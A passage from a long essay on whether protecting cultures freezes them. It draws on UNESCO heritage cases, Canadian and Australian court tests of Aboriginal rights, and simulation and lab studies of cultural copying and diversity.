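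Finally, people come to see their practice as outsiders might, and to take pride in it as something they have, whether or not they still do it. Hafstein's example is his home country, Iceland, where people regard traditional wrestling and putrefied shark as their heritage, although very few of them wrestle and many find the shark disgusting.

The Galichnik wedding changed a great deal when it became a show, so it was not fixed in place in the strict sense. The worry is that organizers and audiences now shape it more than brides and grooms do.

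### A healing ritual on the festival stage

Among the Tumbuka people of northern Malawi, Vimbuza is the name of both an illness and its cure. Believers say that spirits cause the illness, which has mental and physical symptoms. Most patients are women, and a healer takes them into a village house for weeks or months. During the ritual, women and children sing and clap around the patient, drummers play the rhythms of particular spirits, and the patient dances in a trance until the spirits let go. This may take two hours or more than twelve, depending on how many spirits there are and how long each one stays.

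UNESCO proclaimed Vimbuza a masterpiece of humanity's heritage in 2005 and put it on the Representative List in 2008. *'Our Culture is dying'* (Gilman 2022) draws on 2013 interviews by the American folklorist Lisa Gilman, who had studied dance in Malawi since 1995. She found that officials seem to have picked Vimbuza mainly because scholars had already written about it, which made the nomination easier to prepare. The safeguarding plan included legal protection for healers, an inventory, museum programs, leaflets, broadcasts and dance festivals. A new association of healers and dancers also adopted a code of conduct to counter the bad name that "inappropriate practice" had given Vimbuza.

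Some healers welcomed the recognition, but they saw it as recognition of a medicine. One of them, Ms. Chirwa, told Gilman she was glad of it because without the ritual people with the illness would "go crazy and die". Her husband came in to make sure Gilman understood that Vimbuza was *matenda*, illness, and not *chikhalidwe*, culture. Another healer, Ms. Makwakwa, explained that a festival made no sense because possessed people are not in control of themselves, so they won't start and stop on time, keep to the stage or behave as an audience expects. Several healers thought any government interest in Vimbuza should come through the Ministry of Health.

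Some people who would have liked the ritual to disappear welcomed the listing. Many doctors in Malawi are critical of Vimbuza as a treatment, and some Christians call it satanic. Yet Gilman found fundamentalist Christians and medical doctors who were pleased to see it honored as a Malawian dance, as long as the dance was separate from the ritual. This was consistent with their objections, since a dancer on a festival stage does not call spirits or treat patients.

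Hafstein overstates the evidence from this case in concluding that safeguarding has become the greatest single threat to Vimbuza's vitality. Most of the people Gilman interviewed, including most of the healers, had not heard of the listing or noticed any effect from it. A Ms. Kwinika said that government officials "just talk".

More recent fieldwork, however, found that festival performances of Vimbuza had not replaced healing in Malawi's Rumphi district. Kamanga (2025), in *Wazungu missionaries and Vimbuza performers*, reports on interviews and group discussions in three places there. Healers were still practicing, and people with mental illness were still going to them, sometimes instead of to the hospital. The churches that missionaries had founded remained hostile. One retired professor said that Christians danced eight kilometers away so that their church would not see them and expel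 them. UNESCO's recognition, by contrast, improved the ritual's reputation. Local people thought of UNESCO as an organization of *Wazungu*, white foreigners, and it was *Wazungu* missionaries who had condemned Vimbuza. When *Wazungu* declared it worth protecting, and one European woman even became a performer, people concluded that it had been good from the start. Kamanga chose Rumphi because the ritual is especially active there, so the study can't show whether it is declining elsewhere.

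### What a list leaves out

Gilman also asked Malawians what they were afraid of losing. They talked about languages, respect for elders, proper marriages and funerals, and families eating together. Few mentioned dances or folktales until she asked, and those who cared about them valued them mostly for teaching children how to live. The chair of a Tumbuka language and culture association complained that the government defined culture as "just dancing, not a whole way of life".

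A protector that works from lists will favor whatever is easy to name and show. An official can describe a dance, film it and book it for a festival, but cannot put respect for elders on a list. Such a protector can narrow a culture even if every listed practice remains lively. Under Hastings Banda, who ruled Malawi from 1964 to 1994, national events featured dances from each district. According to Gilman, the events helped keep many dances going, but they also created a kind of canon, and dances outside it have been less likely to survive.

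Two of the men she interviewed sat on the board of an organization for reviving the language and culture of the Ngonde, another people of northern Malawi. Their own children had grown up in cities and moved as far away as Britain and Australia. Neither man expected his organization to change that, and one told her that "everything starts at home".

### Binche and the Ca trù clubs

The carnival of Binche, in French-speaking Belgium, is famous for its Gilles, men in padded costumes and tall hats of ostrich feathers. When UNESCO proclaimed the carnival a masterpiece in 2003, its brochure warned that the media and commercial interests had distorted the image of the Gille. Hafstein, relying on research by Markus Tauschek, reports that the town council sought intellectual property protection for the carnival and its distinctive features, to suppress copies and prevent anyone from distorting or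 modifying them.

To own the Gille in this way, the town has to define it. Once the council can take people to court over that definition, a neighboring town that gives its Gille a different hat has a legal problem, and so may a young man from Binche who wants to do the same, unless the council agrees with him. A museum could keep the same definition on file for a century without affecting anyone, because it does harm only when somebody has the power to stop departures from it. The listing also increased the pressure that UNESCO had complained of. In 2012 Belgium reported that the carnival had attracted more visitors and media coverage since the listing.

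Vietnam's experience with Ca trù, a northern tradition of sung poetry, is more encouraging. Cultural authorities helped existing clubs manage themselves better. In 2013 the government told UNESCO that the number of clubs with regular practices and a growing membership had risen from 20 to 60. The government was reporting on its own success, and the number of clubs doesn't show who chooses the songs or whether anyone writes new ones. The increase still matters, because an art needs singers before anyone can revise it. Hafstein cites the clubs as another example of officials turning informal relations into institutions. But the Vietnamese authorities strengthened groups that singers already had, whereas the Hongtong center took responsibilities away from local people.

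### Kutiyattam and the duty to change

The best evidence that protection and change can go together comes from Kutiyattam, a form of Sanskrit theater from Kerala, in southwestern India. Scholars generally consider it the oldest continuously performed theater in the world. Its actors tell stories from the Hindu epics through gestures and facial expressions, and they can improvise for hours on a single line. For centuries only three temple castes performed it, and only in temples, where one act lasts five to forty-one days. Lowthorp trained in the art and carried out about 150 interviews with performers, scholars and officials.

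The performers told her that theater has to change with its audience to survive, and the history of Kutiyattam supports this. In 1949 the actor Painkulam Rama Chakyar took it outside the temple for the first time, inspired by a Christian critic whom the temple did not admit. He later taught students from outside the three castes and led a redesign of the women's costume, which let actresses jump and stride where they had mostly stood still or sat on a stool. Another master, Mani Madhava Chakyar, taught acting roles to his own sons, who belonged by birth to a caste of drummers. Other members of the community tried to have both men banned from temple stages, but today's performers celebrate them for saving the art.

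When India's national academy for music, dance and drama opened in 1953, the education minister, Maulana Azad, said that "traditions cannot be preserved but can only be created afresh". From 1971 the academy paid Kutiyattam masters to teach and students to learn. In 1997 the Ministry of Culture gave the actress Margi Sathi a fellowship to create a new cycle of women's solos about Rama, lasting forty to fifty days. The existing ones were all about Krishna.

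UNESCO proclaimed Kutiyattam a masterpiece in 2001, and in 2007 the academy opened a national center for it. The number of Kutiyattam institutions more than doubled, and many artists earned a stable living for the first time. Artists also created new choreographies, which suggests that the tradition was not fossilizing. There were so many that some artists were troubled, because innovation had traditionally been reserved for senior performers acting for the good of the art.

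Artists also had to accept strict rules on attendance and leave, which many felt as a loss of freedom, and new inequalities arose between artists with institutional posts and those without. Students have little prospect of a salary, because their teachers hold most of the posts and are far from retirement. *Kutiyattam*, a dissertation from the University of California, Riverside, adds that international recognition narrowed access to archived Kutiyattam materials. Foreign clients and performers from the hereditary castes had an advantage over local performers from other castes.

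The boldest reforms came decades before UNESCO took an interest, so they are evidence about Kutiyattam's artists and India's policies more than about international listing. They also show a weakness in the treaty's reliance on consulting communities. If a conscientious protector had arrived in Kerala in 1948 and asked the hereditary performers what Kutiyattam was, many would have answered that it belonged in temples and to three castes. Recording and enforcing that answer, as British officials did with African custom, would have blocked the changes that today's performers consider necessary for the art's survival, and much of the community would have approved. The two masters needed the freedom to defy the people a protector would naturally have consulted.

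### Whether the altered form is a fake

UNESCO uses "folklorization" for the danger that outsiders' demand will turn a practice into a spectacle and estrange the people it came from. In the 1960s the German folklorist Hans Moser expected his colleagues to separate true folk culture from secondhand versions of it. Hermann Bausinger replied that the two are so intertwined that separating them misrepresents both. Hafstein agrees with Bausinger and reclaims "folklorization" to mean that ordinary people learn to see, describe and perform their own culture as folklorists do. He regards this as a normal part of modern life.

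His happiest example is the Belgian fry hut. In 2014 the National Union of Fryers began collecting signatures, eventually more than 50,000, to have fries recognized as heritage. Much as a folklorist might, the union described each hut's regular customers as a "tribe" and noted that two fryers in the same village will make fries that taste different. By 2016 all three of Belgium's language communities had put fry-hut culture on their inventories. Belgians have gone on eating fries, and the country also has two fry museums, a Week of the Fry and a festival at which the public chooses the best hut in Brussels.

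Hafstein is right not to call the altered forms inauthentic. Calling them that would bring back Waldron's snapshot, since somebody would have to decide which version was the real one. But a person can give up on authenticity and still object to what happened to Vimbuza. Ms. Makwakwa complained that the festival dance could not serve the ritual's purpose, and her complaint would have been just as good if the ritual had been invented last year. The fryers, unlike the healers, had started the campaign themselves.

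Because of this difference, Gilman suggests that UNESCO treat keeping a practice going and showing it to outsiders as separate aims, and let people choose what to show. Her hypothetical candidate is *malipenga*, in which teams of men from neighboring villages compete in marching dances to the sound of gourd bugles. It already attracts crowds, so visitors could come and watch. She still expects problems. Organizers might shorten the contests, singers might choose songs that suit strangers, and men would earn money that women would not. Tourists could also create demand for one standard version, which would discourage the inventiveness that has kept the dance popular for decades.

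### Which kinds of protection fix a practice

Much of this evidence comes from ethnographers who each spent a long time in one place. Foster (2015) introduces six such studies and three comparative commentaries in *UNESCO on the Ground*, a collection from which Hafstein took several of his examples. These studies are good at explaining how a listing affected a particular village or troupe, but they can't establish how often listing does harm. Hafstein acknowledges exceptions to the pattern he describes.

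Still, the differences between the cases help to identify the cause. Public money did not stop Kutiyattam from changing, because the academy paid for teaching and learning, the Ministry of Culture paid for a new work, and neither required the art to stay as it was. Recording a practice seems harmless as long as nobody has to match the recording. Publicity made Vimbuza more respectable around Rumphi without changing how healers worked. The risk is greater when an official description becomes a rule, as Binche's council wanted and as could happen with a healers' code of conduct. It is also greater when performers depend on organizers who want the same twenty-minute performance every time, or when a new body takes over decisions that practitioners used to make. A protector that supports only a few practices can also leave the rest to die out, as seems to have happened to some dances in Malawi.

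Under the three tests of a living tradition, the first question about any protection scheme is whether practitioners lose anything by changing the practice. Under UNESCO they usually lose little, partly because UNESCO is weak. Aalst could keep its floats because the committee had no power beyond its own list, and many Vimbuza healers were unaffected by the safeguarding plan because it never reached them. A controller could carry out every such plan in full, in every village, indefinitely. The healers' code of conduct, which probably made little difference in 2013, would then determine who could heal and how.

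## When legal rights depend on being traditional

A court's decision about what is traditional can have more serious consequences than UNESCO's removal of a carnival from a list, because it can determine whether someone is convicted for selling a fish. Several settler countries now give special rights to the descendants of their first peoples, and their courts often decide who holds these rights by asking what is traditional. Many of the judges who made these rules also warned against freezing a culture in place, but the rules have still penalized change.

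### Ten salmon

In September 1987 Dorothy Van der Peet, a member of the Stó:lō people of British Columbia, sold ten sockeye salmon to a non-Indigenous buyer for fifty dollars. Other Stó:lō had caught the fish under a license for food and ceremonial fishing, and federal regulations banned selling or bartering such fish. Prosecutors charged her, and she argued that section 35(1) of Canada's Constitution Act, 1982, which recognizes existing Aboriginal rights, protected her people's right to sell fish. She lost at trial, won her first appeal, and lost the second. In *R. v. Van der Peet* (1996), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against her by seven votes to two.

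Chief Justice Antonio Lamer, writing for the majority, set out a test that has three steps, as Elliott explains in *Fifty Dollars of Fish*. The court first describes precisely the activity claimed as a right. It then asks whether that activity belonged to a practice, custom or tradition integral to the people's distinctive culture before contact with Europeans. Finally, it asks whether the modern activity continues the old one. A practice is integral if it was central and significant, and the culture would have been fundamentally different without it. It need not be unique to the people, but it cannot have arisen solely in response to European influence.

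The Stó:lō exchanged salmon before Europeans came, but the trial judge found that this trade was occasional and incidental to fishing for food and ceremonies, and the majority accepted his finding. By 1846, some 140 years before Van der Peet sold her fish, the Stó:lō were selling salmon commercially around the posts of the Hudson's Bay Company, a British fur-trading firm. The majority considered this trade different in kind from the earlier exchange, and it was too recent to support her claim.

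The court did recognize a right to trade commercially in *R. v. Gladstone*, decided the same day. It found that the Heiltsuk, a people of the central coast of British Columbia, had traded herring spawn before contact on a scale that made the trade integral to their culture. Two neighboring peoples who wanted to do much the same thing in 1996 could therefore have different rights because of what their ancestors had done two centuries earlier.

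Lamer wanted a limit because an Aboriginal right can prevail over ordinary federal and provincial laws, and Elliott agrees that courts could not give such force to every feature of traditional life. The two dissenting judges agreed that a limit was needed but drew it elsewhere. Claire L'Heureux-Dubé would have protected a practice that had been integral to the culture for a substantial continuous period, before or after contact. She thought twenty to fifty years was enough. Her rule would let a people acquire new protected customs, though each would have to last its first decades without protection. Beverley McLachlin would have recognized a right to draw a moderate livelihood from the land or waters a people had traditionally used, in a modern manner and within the limits of conservation and safety. Under her rule, it would hardly matter how people fished or whether they ate the catch or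 sold it.

Critics said that the majority had frozen Aboriginal rights at the moment of contact. Barsh and Henderson, in *The Supreme Court's Van der Peet Trilogy*, argued that outsiders cannot measure how central a practice is to a culture, and may dismiss as incidental what its members value most. They added that the parts of a culture depend on one another and change in importance over time. To show non-Indigenous readers how it feels to be subject to the test, they imagined a court applying it to Quebec. The judges accept that Quebecers love hockey but find no proof that anyone played it there in 1763, when France ceded the colony to Britain. Indigenous Foundations' *Van der Peet case* reports a similar complaint that courts do not apply this standard to anyone else. If they did, only what Europeans were doing before contact would count as integral to Euro-Canadian culture.

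### A right to a modern house

The court answered some of this criticism a decade later. Dale Sappier and Clark Polchies, who were Maliseet, had taken sixteen hardwood logs from public land in New Brunswick to build Polchies a house, with the leftovers going to the community as firewood. Darrell Gray, who was Mi'kmaw, had taken four bird's-eye maples to make cabinets and tables, according to York University's *SCC Upholds Logging for "Domestic Uses"* (2007). The government argued that large permanent houses of milled lumber had no basis in traditional Maliseet culture.

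The Supreme Court of Canada cleared all three men in *R. v. Sappier; R. v. Gray* (2006). Justice Michel Bastarache replied that the government surely could not mean to limit them to building wigwams. He said a right to cut wood for a temporary shelter must be able to evolve into a right to cut wood, by modern means, for a modern house. He also dropped the idea that a practice must be at the core of a people's identity, and held that something people did merely to survive could qualify.

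The judgment loosened the rules on how people may carry on an old practice, but it kept the rules on when the practice began and what it was for. Claimants still had to base their claims on the way of life before European contact. They could use the wood only for domestic purposes, and could not sell or barter it even to pay for building a house. Justice Ian Binnie disagreed on this point. He would have let people trade the wood among themselves, because Indigenous communities had divided up their work long before Europeans came. Under the majority's rule, a Maliseet carpenter may fell a maple with a chainsaw to make himself a table, but not to make one for sale to his neighbor, even if he spends the money on his own roof.

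### The tide of history

The Yorta Yorta live along the Murray and Goulburn rivers, on the border between the Australian states of Victoria and New South Wales. In the 1990s they claimed native title, a right to land that depends on a people's traditional laws and customs, over public land and waters there. In 1998 Justice Howard Olney of the Federal Court rejected the claim. He found that "the tide of history" had washed away any real observance of their traditional customs before the end of the nineteenth century. The phrase came from *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992), in which Australia's High Court first recognized native title.

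Olney relied heavily on the memoirs of Edward Curr, a sheep farmer who had lived in the area in the 1840s, and gave them more weight than much of what the claimants said about their own traditions. Witnesses told him that they took only as much food from the land as they needed. Olney called the practice commendable but held that it was not traditional, because Curr had seen their ancestors do otherwise. He also relied on an 1881 petition in which Aboriginal men asked the colonial governor for land to farm and raise stock on, because settlers and the government had taken all of theirs. He treated the petition as evidence that they had given up their traditional way of life, and it helped defeat their descendants' claim more than a century later.

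On appeal in 2001, two of the three judges agreed that a "frozen in time" approach to tradition would be wrong, but they decided that Olney had not taken one, and the claim failed again. The third, Chief Justice Michael Black, thought Olney's idea of tradition had been too narrow and would have sent the case back to him.

The High Court dismissed the final appeal in 2002 by five votes to two. The majority held that a people's observance of its traditional laws and customs must have continued "substantially uninterrupted" since Britain claimed sovereignty. Some change or adaptation would not necessarily defeat a claim. But if a society had ceased to exist as a body of people living by those laws, its descendants could not regain the old rights by taking up those laws again. The same test would treat the revival of Hebrew as the start of a new tradition.

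The dissenting judges, Mary Gaudron and Michael Kirby, would have counted laws and customs as traditional if they originated in the past and the people had made any changes in line with their own values and customs. This is close to the revision test for a living tradition, which depends on who made the changes and on what basis, regardless of how much changed.

### How the burden of proof penalizes change

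Australian law requires claimants to prove continuity, so a judge can accept that cultures change and still rule against the people who changed most. Claimants need evidence of what a custom was at the start and what it is now. If the custom has changed, they also have to show that each change was an adaptation and not a break.

Suppose a judge has nothing against change and has an 85 percent chance of accepting any one change to a custom as an adaptation. A people whose custom has changed once since 1788 has an 85 percent chance of success. If the custom has changed five times, and the judge decides on each change independently, the chance falls to about 44 percent.

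Real claimants have a harder time proving continuity because settlers wrote most of the early records, and the worst gaps fall in the decades when disease, violence and eviction did the most damage. The High Court acknowledged that European settlement had profoundly affected Aboriginal societies, but it did not treat the cause of an interruption as an excuse for it.

Canadian judges have tried to lighten the burden. In the logging case, there was very little evidence about how people had gathered wood before contact, so Bastarache inferred the practice from the obvious importance of wood. But claimants cannot count on such help. In *Mitchell v. Minister of National Revenue* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada said that Aboriginal rights are not frozen in their pre-contact form, but it rejected a Mohawk chief's claim to bring goods over the United States border duty-free. It saw too little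 evidence that his ancestors had traded across the St. Lawrence River.

A controller that recorded everything could remove much of this difficulty, since future claimants would never lack evidence. But the same archive would also show every departure from the original, including the thousands of small ones that now go unnoticed. Whether that helped or hurt claimants would depend on what the rule required them to prove.

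### Reindeer herding with modern equipment

The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, considers how minorities practise their cultures now. Article 27 of the covenant protects the right of people in minorities to enjoy their own culture. In *Länsman v Finland* (1994), reindeer herders from the Sami, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia and Finland, complained that stone quarrying on a mountainside would disturb their herds. The committee said that Article 27 protects more than traditional livelihoods, and that herders who had adapted their methods and used modern technology could still rely on it.

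The herders still lost, because the committee found that they had been able to take part in the decision and that the quarrying so far was too limited to deny them their culture. It warned that mining on a larger scale might. The herders' use of snowmobiles did not count against them. In 2021 Norway's Supreme Court relied on the same article when it held that the licenses for two wind farms on the Fosen peninsula were invalid because of the farms' effect on Sami herding. The turbines kept running, and the herders later settled with the owners.

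Under Article 27, an outside judge still has to decide whether herding is part of Sami culture, and a Sami accountant whose office stood beside the quarry would probably have had no case. But the judge compares herding as people do it now with herding as it would be after the quarry opened, so the herders don't have to show that it resembles the herding of 1750.

### Custom in writing

Written descriptions can also affect how people govern themselves, as Ranger found in colonial Africa. The legal historian Martin Chanock traced this effect in the courts of colonial Malawi and Zambia in *Law, Custom and Social Order* (1985). Before colonial rule, elders hearing a dispute over a marriage or a debt might cite custom while they looked for a settlement both families could accept, and the next dispute could end differently. Once officials treated statements about custom as rules of law, courts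 had much less room to adapt them to each case.

South Africa's Constitutional Court has since tried to restore communities' freedom to change their customs. When a chief of the Valoyi, a community in Limpopo province, died in 1968 without a son, his brother succeeded him because the chief's daughter, Tinyiko Shilubana, could not inherit the position as a woman. In the 1990s the community's traditional authorities decided that she should become chief. Her cousin sued, and two lower courts sided with him because past practice favored him. In *Shilubana v Nwamitwa* (2008), the Constitutional Court reversed them, holding that courts must consider past practice but also respect a community's power to develop its own law.

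### Why a fixed description discourages change

Courts in Canada, Australia and colonial Africa all needed descriptions of a culture that wouldn't vary with the witness, because an outside judge has to treat similar cases alike. When rights depend on such a description, land, fish or exemptions go to people who match it. Members then have a reason to stay close to it, or at least appear to, and if any of them want to change something, their relatives may have a financial interest in stopping them. The judges created this pressure while trying to decide who was entitled to what, whereas the heritage office in the imaginary village created it on purpose by paying people to match a film.

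The pressure varies by country. Canada's test is based on practices from before contact, so a Stó:lō family that takes up a new trade keeps its right to fish for food but gets no protection for the new trade. This favors old activities over new ones without forbidding the new ones. The penalty can be greater in Australia, where a people that stops observing its traditional laws may lose the basis of its title altogether.

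These cases are good evidence that people have lost rights because their ancestors changed. They are weaker evidence that people now avoid changing to keep their rights, since courts hear from people who sue, not from those who quietly decided against a new custom. The men who signed the 1881 petition could not have known that it would matter in 1998, but their descendants know that changing can lose them rights, as would anyone living under a controller that announced such a rule in advance.

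### Rights that survive a change of practice

A right to land depends less on staying traditional, because the owner can usually put the land to a new use. In *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia* (1997), the Supreme Court of Canada held that Aboriginal title allows a people to use its land for purposes that need not come from its distinctive culture. The people must prove that it occupied the land exclusively when Britain claimed sovereignty, but it doesn't have to go on living as it did then. The judges still limited some new uses according to past ones. They said that a people whose title rested on hunting could not strip-mine the hunting ground unless it first surrendered the land to the Crown. In 2014 the court restated the limit in terms of what future generations would need from the land, which leaves more room for new uses.

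Title is also far more valuable than a right to fish for food, so other people resist it more. The Wolastoqey, called Maliseet in the logging judgment, began a claim in 2021 to a large part of New Brunswick, including land that timber companies own. In December 2025, the province's Court of Appeal ruled that courts cannot declare Aboriginal title over privately owned land, because title means exclusive use and occupation. Fasken's *New Brunswick Court of Appeal Finds Aboriginal Title Cannot Co-Exist* (2026) explains that the Wolastoqey could still obtain a finding of title that could lead to compensation. On May 28, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal and gave no reasons. St.Pierre's *Supreme Court silence leaves questions lingering over Aboriginal title and private property* (2026) describes this as leaving the national question unanswered. In August 2025, a trial court in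 British Columbia had declared title over an area that included private land. Compensation would put no conditions on how the Wolastoqey live, but money can't replace a place where they can live together and raise their children.

Another approach is to recognize a people's power to make law and let them decide their own customs. Barsh and Henderson argued for this in 1997, saying that Canadian courts should accept whole Indigenous legal systems instead of picking out single activities. They took *Mabo* as their model, a year before Olney used a sentence from *Mabo* to reject the Yorta Yorta claim. Recognizing a legal system does little for the people who live by it if a court can later decide that the system no longer exists.

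A Quebec judge moved partway toward their proposal in November 2023. Two Mohawk men, Derek White and Hunter Montour, faced charges over tobacco they had brought into Canada without paying tax. Justice Sophie Bourque proposed replacing the *Van der Peet* test. *Quebec decision on Mohawk tobacco trade a 'game-changing advancement' in Aboriginal law* (Macnab, 2023) reports that, under her test, a court would ask whether the people's own traditional legal system protected the right. She also recognized a general right to economic development, so the men did not have to prove that their ancestors had traded tobacco in any particular way. *The Superior Court Proposes To Replace the Van der Peet Test* (Fasken, 2024) reports that Quebec's attorney general appealed within a month. Under the new test, the activity itself would not have to be traditional, but a court would still have to work out what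 the traditional legal system was.

Leitch (2024), in *A Misstep on the Road to Reconciliation*, doubts that court battles over such tests achieve much, and prefers new treaties and legislation drafted with Indigenous peoples. The treaty of the Nisga'a, in northwestern British Columbia, supports his view. Since 2000 it has given them their own government, which can make laws about their language and culture. It also gives them a share of the salmon, which they may sell under certain conditions without having to prove what their ancestors sold. But the treaty is also rigid, because the Nisga'a cannot amend it without the agreement of Canada and, on many subjects, the province.

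Even if a group's rights don't depend on its practices, somebody has to decide who belongs to the group. Patten's lineage account would help a court recognize the group through its upbringing of children, without a list of customs, but disputes about individual members would remain. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), a tribal rule admitted the children of men who married outsiders but excluded the children of women who did. The US Supreme Court left the matter to the tribe. The Pueblo, a self-governing community in New Mexico, voted to change the rule in 2012, more than thirty years after Julia Martinez and her daughter lost their case. A controller that left such decisions to the group would also have had to let them wait for that vote.

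## Change through contact, borrowing and isolation

A controller could change cultures a great deal by deciding where to build roads, even if it refused to define anyone's customs and left every dispute over membership to the group concerned. Roads, visas, schools and translation all affect how often people of different cultures meet, and people who meet copy one another. The Stó:lō began selling salmon commercially once there were trading posts to sell to.

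Anyone protecting diversity therefore has to choose between contact and isolation, and both have drawbacks. Contact gives a group ideas it would not have come up with alone, but groups become more alike as they copy each other. Isolation keeps groups different, but a small isolated group may end up with fewer skills because it has few people to invent things or remember them.

### Axelrod's villages

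If people grow more alike whenever they interact, it is puzzling that any differences remain. The political scientist Axelrod (1997), in *The Dissemination of Culture*, tried to explain it with a computer model of 100 villages on a ten-by-ten grid. Each village's culture consists of five features, such as language, religion or style of dress, and each feature has one of ten possible traits, numbered 0 to 9. A culture is therefore a string of five digits. The villages start with random cultures, and the program then repeats three steps:

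1. Pick a village at random, and pick one of its neighbors to the north, south, east or west.
2. Let the two interact with a probability equal to the share of features on which they already agree.
3. If they interact, choose a feature on which they differ and give the first village its neighbor's trait.

In Axelrod's starting grid, one village has the culture 82330 and its southern neighbor has 67730. They agree on the last two of five features, so if the program picks this pair, they interact with probability 0.4. Suppose they do, and the northern village copies its neighbor's first feature. Its culture becomes 62330, which matches its neighbor's on three features, so the next time the program picks the pair, the probability is 0.6. If no other village influenced them, the two would become identical after five or six meetings on average.

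Neighbors with no traits in common cannot interact. About 59 percent of neighboring pairs start out this way (0.9⁵), but most of them interact later, after one village copies from a third village a trait that the other has. In the run that Axelrod describes in detail, change stopped after about 81,000 steps, leaving three cultures, one of which covered about 95 of the 100 villages. The median over 100 such runs was also three cultures, though 14 percent ended with one and 10 percent with more than six.

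In Axelrod's model, fewer cultures survived when villages had contact with more neighbors. As the number of neighbors per village rose from four to eight to twelve, the average number of surviving cultures fell from 3.4 to 2.5 to 1.5, averaged across nine combinations of feature and trait counts. Less obviously, villages with more cultural features became more alike. With ten traits per feature, every run with ten or fifteen features instead of five ended in a single culture, because neighbors were more likely to have at least one trait in common.

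Small cultures also tend to lose their customs in this model, even though nobody looks down on them. Suppose six villages stand in a row, four with one dialect and two with another, and the dialects differ in a single feature. Only the villages on either side of the boundary can change, and the boundary is equally likely to move in either direction. It has to move two steps to eliminate the smaller dialect and four to eliminate the larger, so the larger one survives two times out of three. When a minority's custom disappears, that is therefore weak evidence that it was worse, or even less convenient, than the majority's.

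### Diversity that cannot change

*Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture* gives a short formal argument that every run of the model eventually reaches a state it cannot leave. In that state, each pair of neighbors either agrees on everything and has nothing left to copy, or agrees on nothing and no longer interacts. The surviving cultures can never change again, though a protector who counted them each year would report complete success.

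These frozen differences are also fragile. Two years before his article appeared, Axelrod (1995) guessed in *Potential Extensions of Axelrod's Culture Model* that random changes in villages' traits, which modelers call cultural drift, could remove variety. A village might by chance acquire a trait of a neighbor with which it had shared none, and the two could then start copying each other again. In *The Complexity of Cooperation*, which reprints the article, he recalls testing drift at a reviewer's request and getting results too complicated to explain coherently.

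In *Global culture* (2003), the physicists Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues ran a simulated population until its cultures stopped changing. They then changed one feature at one site, let the population settle again, and kept repeating this. The cultures gradually merged until only one remained, so their differences had lasted only because nothing disturbed them.

Klemm and colleagues then made random changes a permanent part of the process. The outcome depended on how often these changes occurred compared with how long one change takes either to disappear or to spread to everyone. For a population of N sites, that time is roughly N multiplied by the natural logarithm of N, counted in steps of the program, or about 20,000 steps for 2,500 sites. If random changes occur less than once in that time, copying has time to finish and the population spends most of its time in one shared culture, occasionally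 moving to another. If they occur more often, new differences appear faster than copying can remove them, and the population stays diverse and keeps changing.

The threshold depends heavily on population size. For 250,000 sites it is about 3.1 million steps, so each site needs to change far less often to keep the population diverse. In a very large population, almost any amount of inventiveness is enough. This is the most hopeful result in the literature for a controller with billions of subjects, but it is discouraging for a valley of three hundred people who all know each other.

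But random change may not produce variety between cultures. As the changes become more frequent, the patches of agreement shrink, until people differ from their neighbors nearly as much as from strangers. In *Local Convergence and Global Diversity* (2011), Andreas Flache and Michael Macy found that diversity is sturdier when groups influence their members jointly instead of one neighbor at a time. They concluded that the world's diversity may depend on the ability of groups to discourage experiments. This suggests that pressure to conform helps keep cultures distinct, which should trouble anyone who wants distinct cultures whose members can freely revise them.

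All of these models treat traits as labels with no practical benefit. In *Model 10*, a tutorial that rebuilds Axelrod's simulation, Alex Mesoudi points out that people might readily copy a beneficial trait from someone otherwise unlike them. For example, a farmer may want a neighbor's seed even if they have different religions. UC Merced's *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning* (2026) summarizes a newer model by Paul Smaldino, in which people copy whichever group knows more about local conditions.

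The one real case Axelrod found to check his model against also contradicted it. In the model, very large territories end up with fewer cultures than medium-sized ones. In the Solomon Islands, bigger islands have more languages, about one more for every additional 190 square miles. Axelrod attributed this to languages drifting apart on large islands and to the more varied environments there, both of which he had left out of the model. His model shows that copying can leave differences in place and that those differences may have stopped changing, but it can't predict how many cultures a real region will have.

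### Groups that meet only sometimes

If contact and isolation both have drawbacks, some of each may be better than either alone. Derex and Boyd (2016) tested this in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*. They had 144 students in Montpellier play a computer game in 24 groups of six. Each player had 72 turns to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by combining ingredients three at a time, and better remedies earned more money. Some combinations unlocked a new ingredient. The discoveries lay along two paths, A and B, and nobody could get beyond the third discovery on one path without the third discovery from the other.

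In half of the groups, players saw after every turn what all five others had made. Each of the other groups consisted of three pairs, and for the first 36 turns players saw only their partner's work. After that, one player at a time visited another pair for three turns and then returned to their own.

None of the twelve fully connected groups made both of the third-level discoveries. Seven of the twelve partly connected groups did, and all seven then combined them into something more advanced. The fully connected groups were ahead early on. Their players quickly copied whoever was doing best, so everyone followed the same path, and on average they made their best remedy by turn 35. The pairs were slower but often followed different paths, so visitors brought something new. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to choose the same path, so their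 visitors brought nothing new.

Derex and Boyd designed a game in which progress requires mixing, so mixing helped, as expected. The experiment also showed that people given full information threw away the variety they would need later, because they gained by doing so. The game made copying effortless, so no group could forget what it knew. An earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found instead that better-connected groups did better. Their players were searching a map where they could jump to any point at any time, so a group that had settled on a poor spot could still find a good one. Being stuck matters more in a game like Derex and Boyd's, where each invention depends on earlier ones.

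The possibility of forgetting comes back in Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, a computer model of 600 people living in one, five, ten or sixty groups of equal size. They invent things, copy the others in their group, and occasionally visit another group. The more complex an item is, the more likely people are to copy it badly. The best arrangement depended on how much variety a new invention required:

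| What a person needs in order to improve an item | Arrangement that reached the greatest complexity |
|---|---|
| Only the items leading up to it | One group of 600 |
| Some items from other lines of invention | Five groups of 120 |
| Many items from other lines of invention | Ten groups of 60 |

Sixty groups of ten did badly throughout because too few people saw each invention for it to survive. In the version with ten groups, the benefit of division was also lost when people visited other groups ten times as often, as the groups became alike and their inventions less complex.

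Players of the board game Go, like those in the Montpellier game, tend to play a winning move when they can all see it. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that, after the Second World War, opening moves were most varied when players belonged to many small communities. Variety declined as international play and then the internet brought players into fewer, larger groups. This decline began before superhuman programs arrived.

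Complexity is a reasonable measure for medicines and boats, but an odd one for prayers or lullabies. A culture with forty simple songs isn't less developed than one with a single symphony. These studies support partial contact for the sake of skill, but they don't show how much a culture's members should give up for it.

### Tasmania

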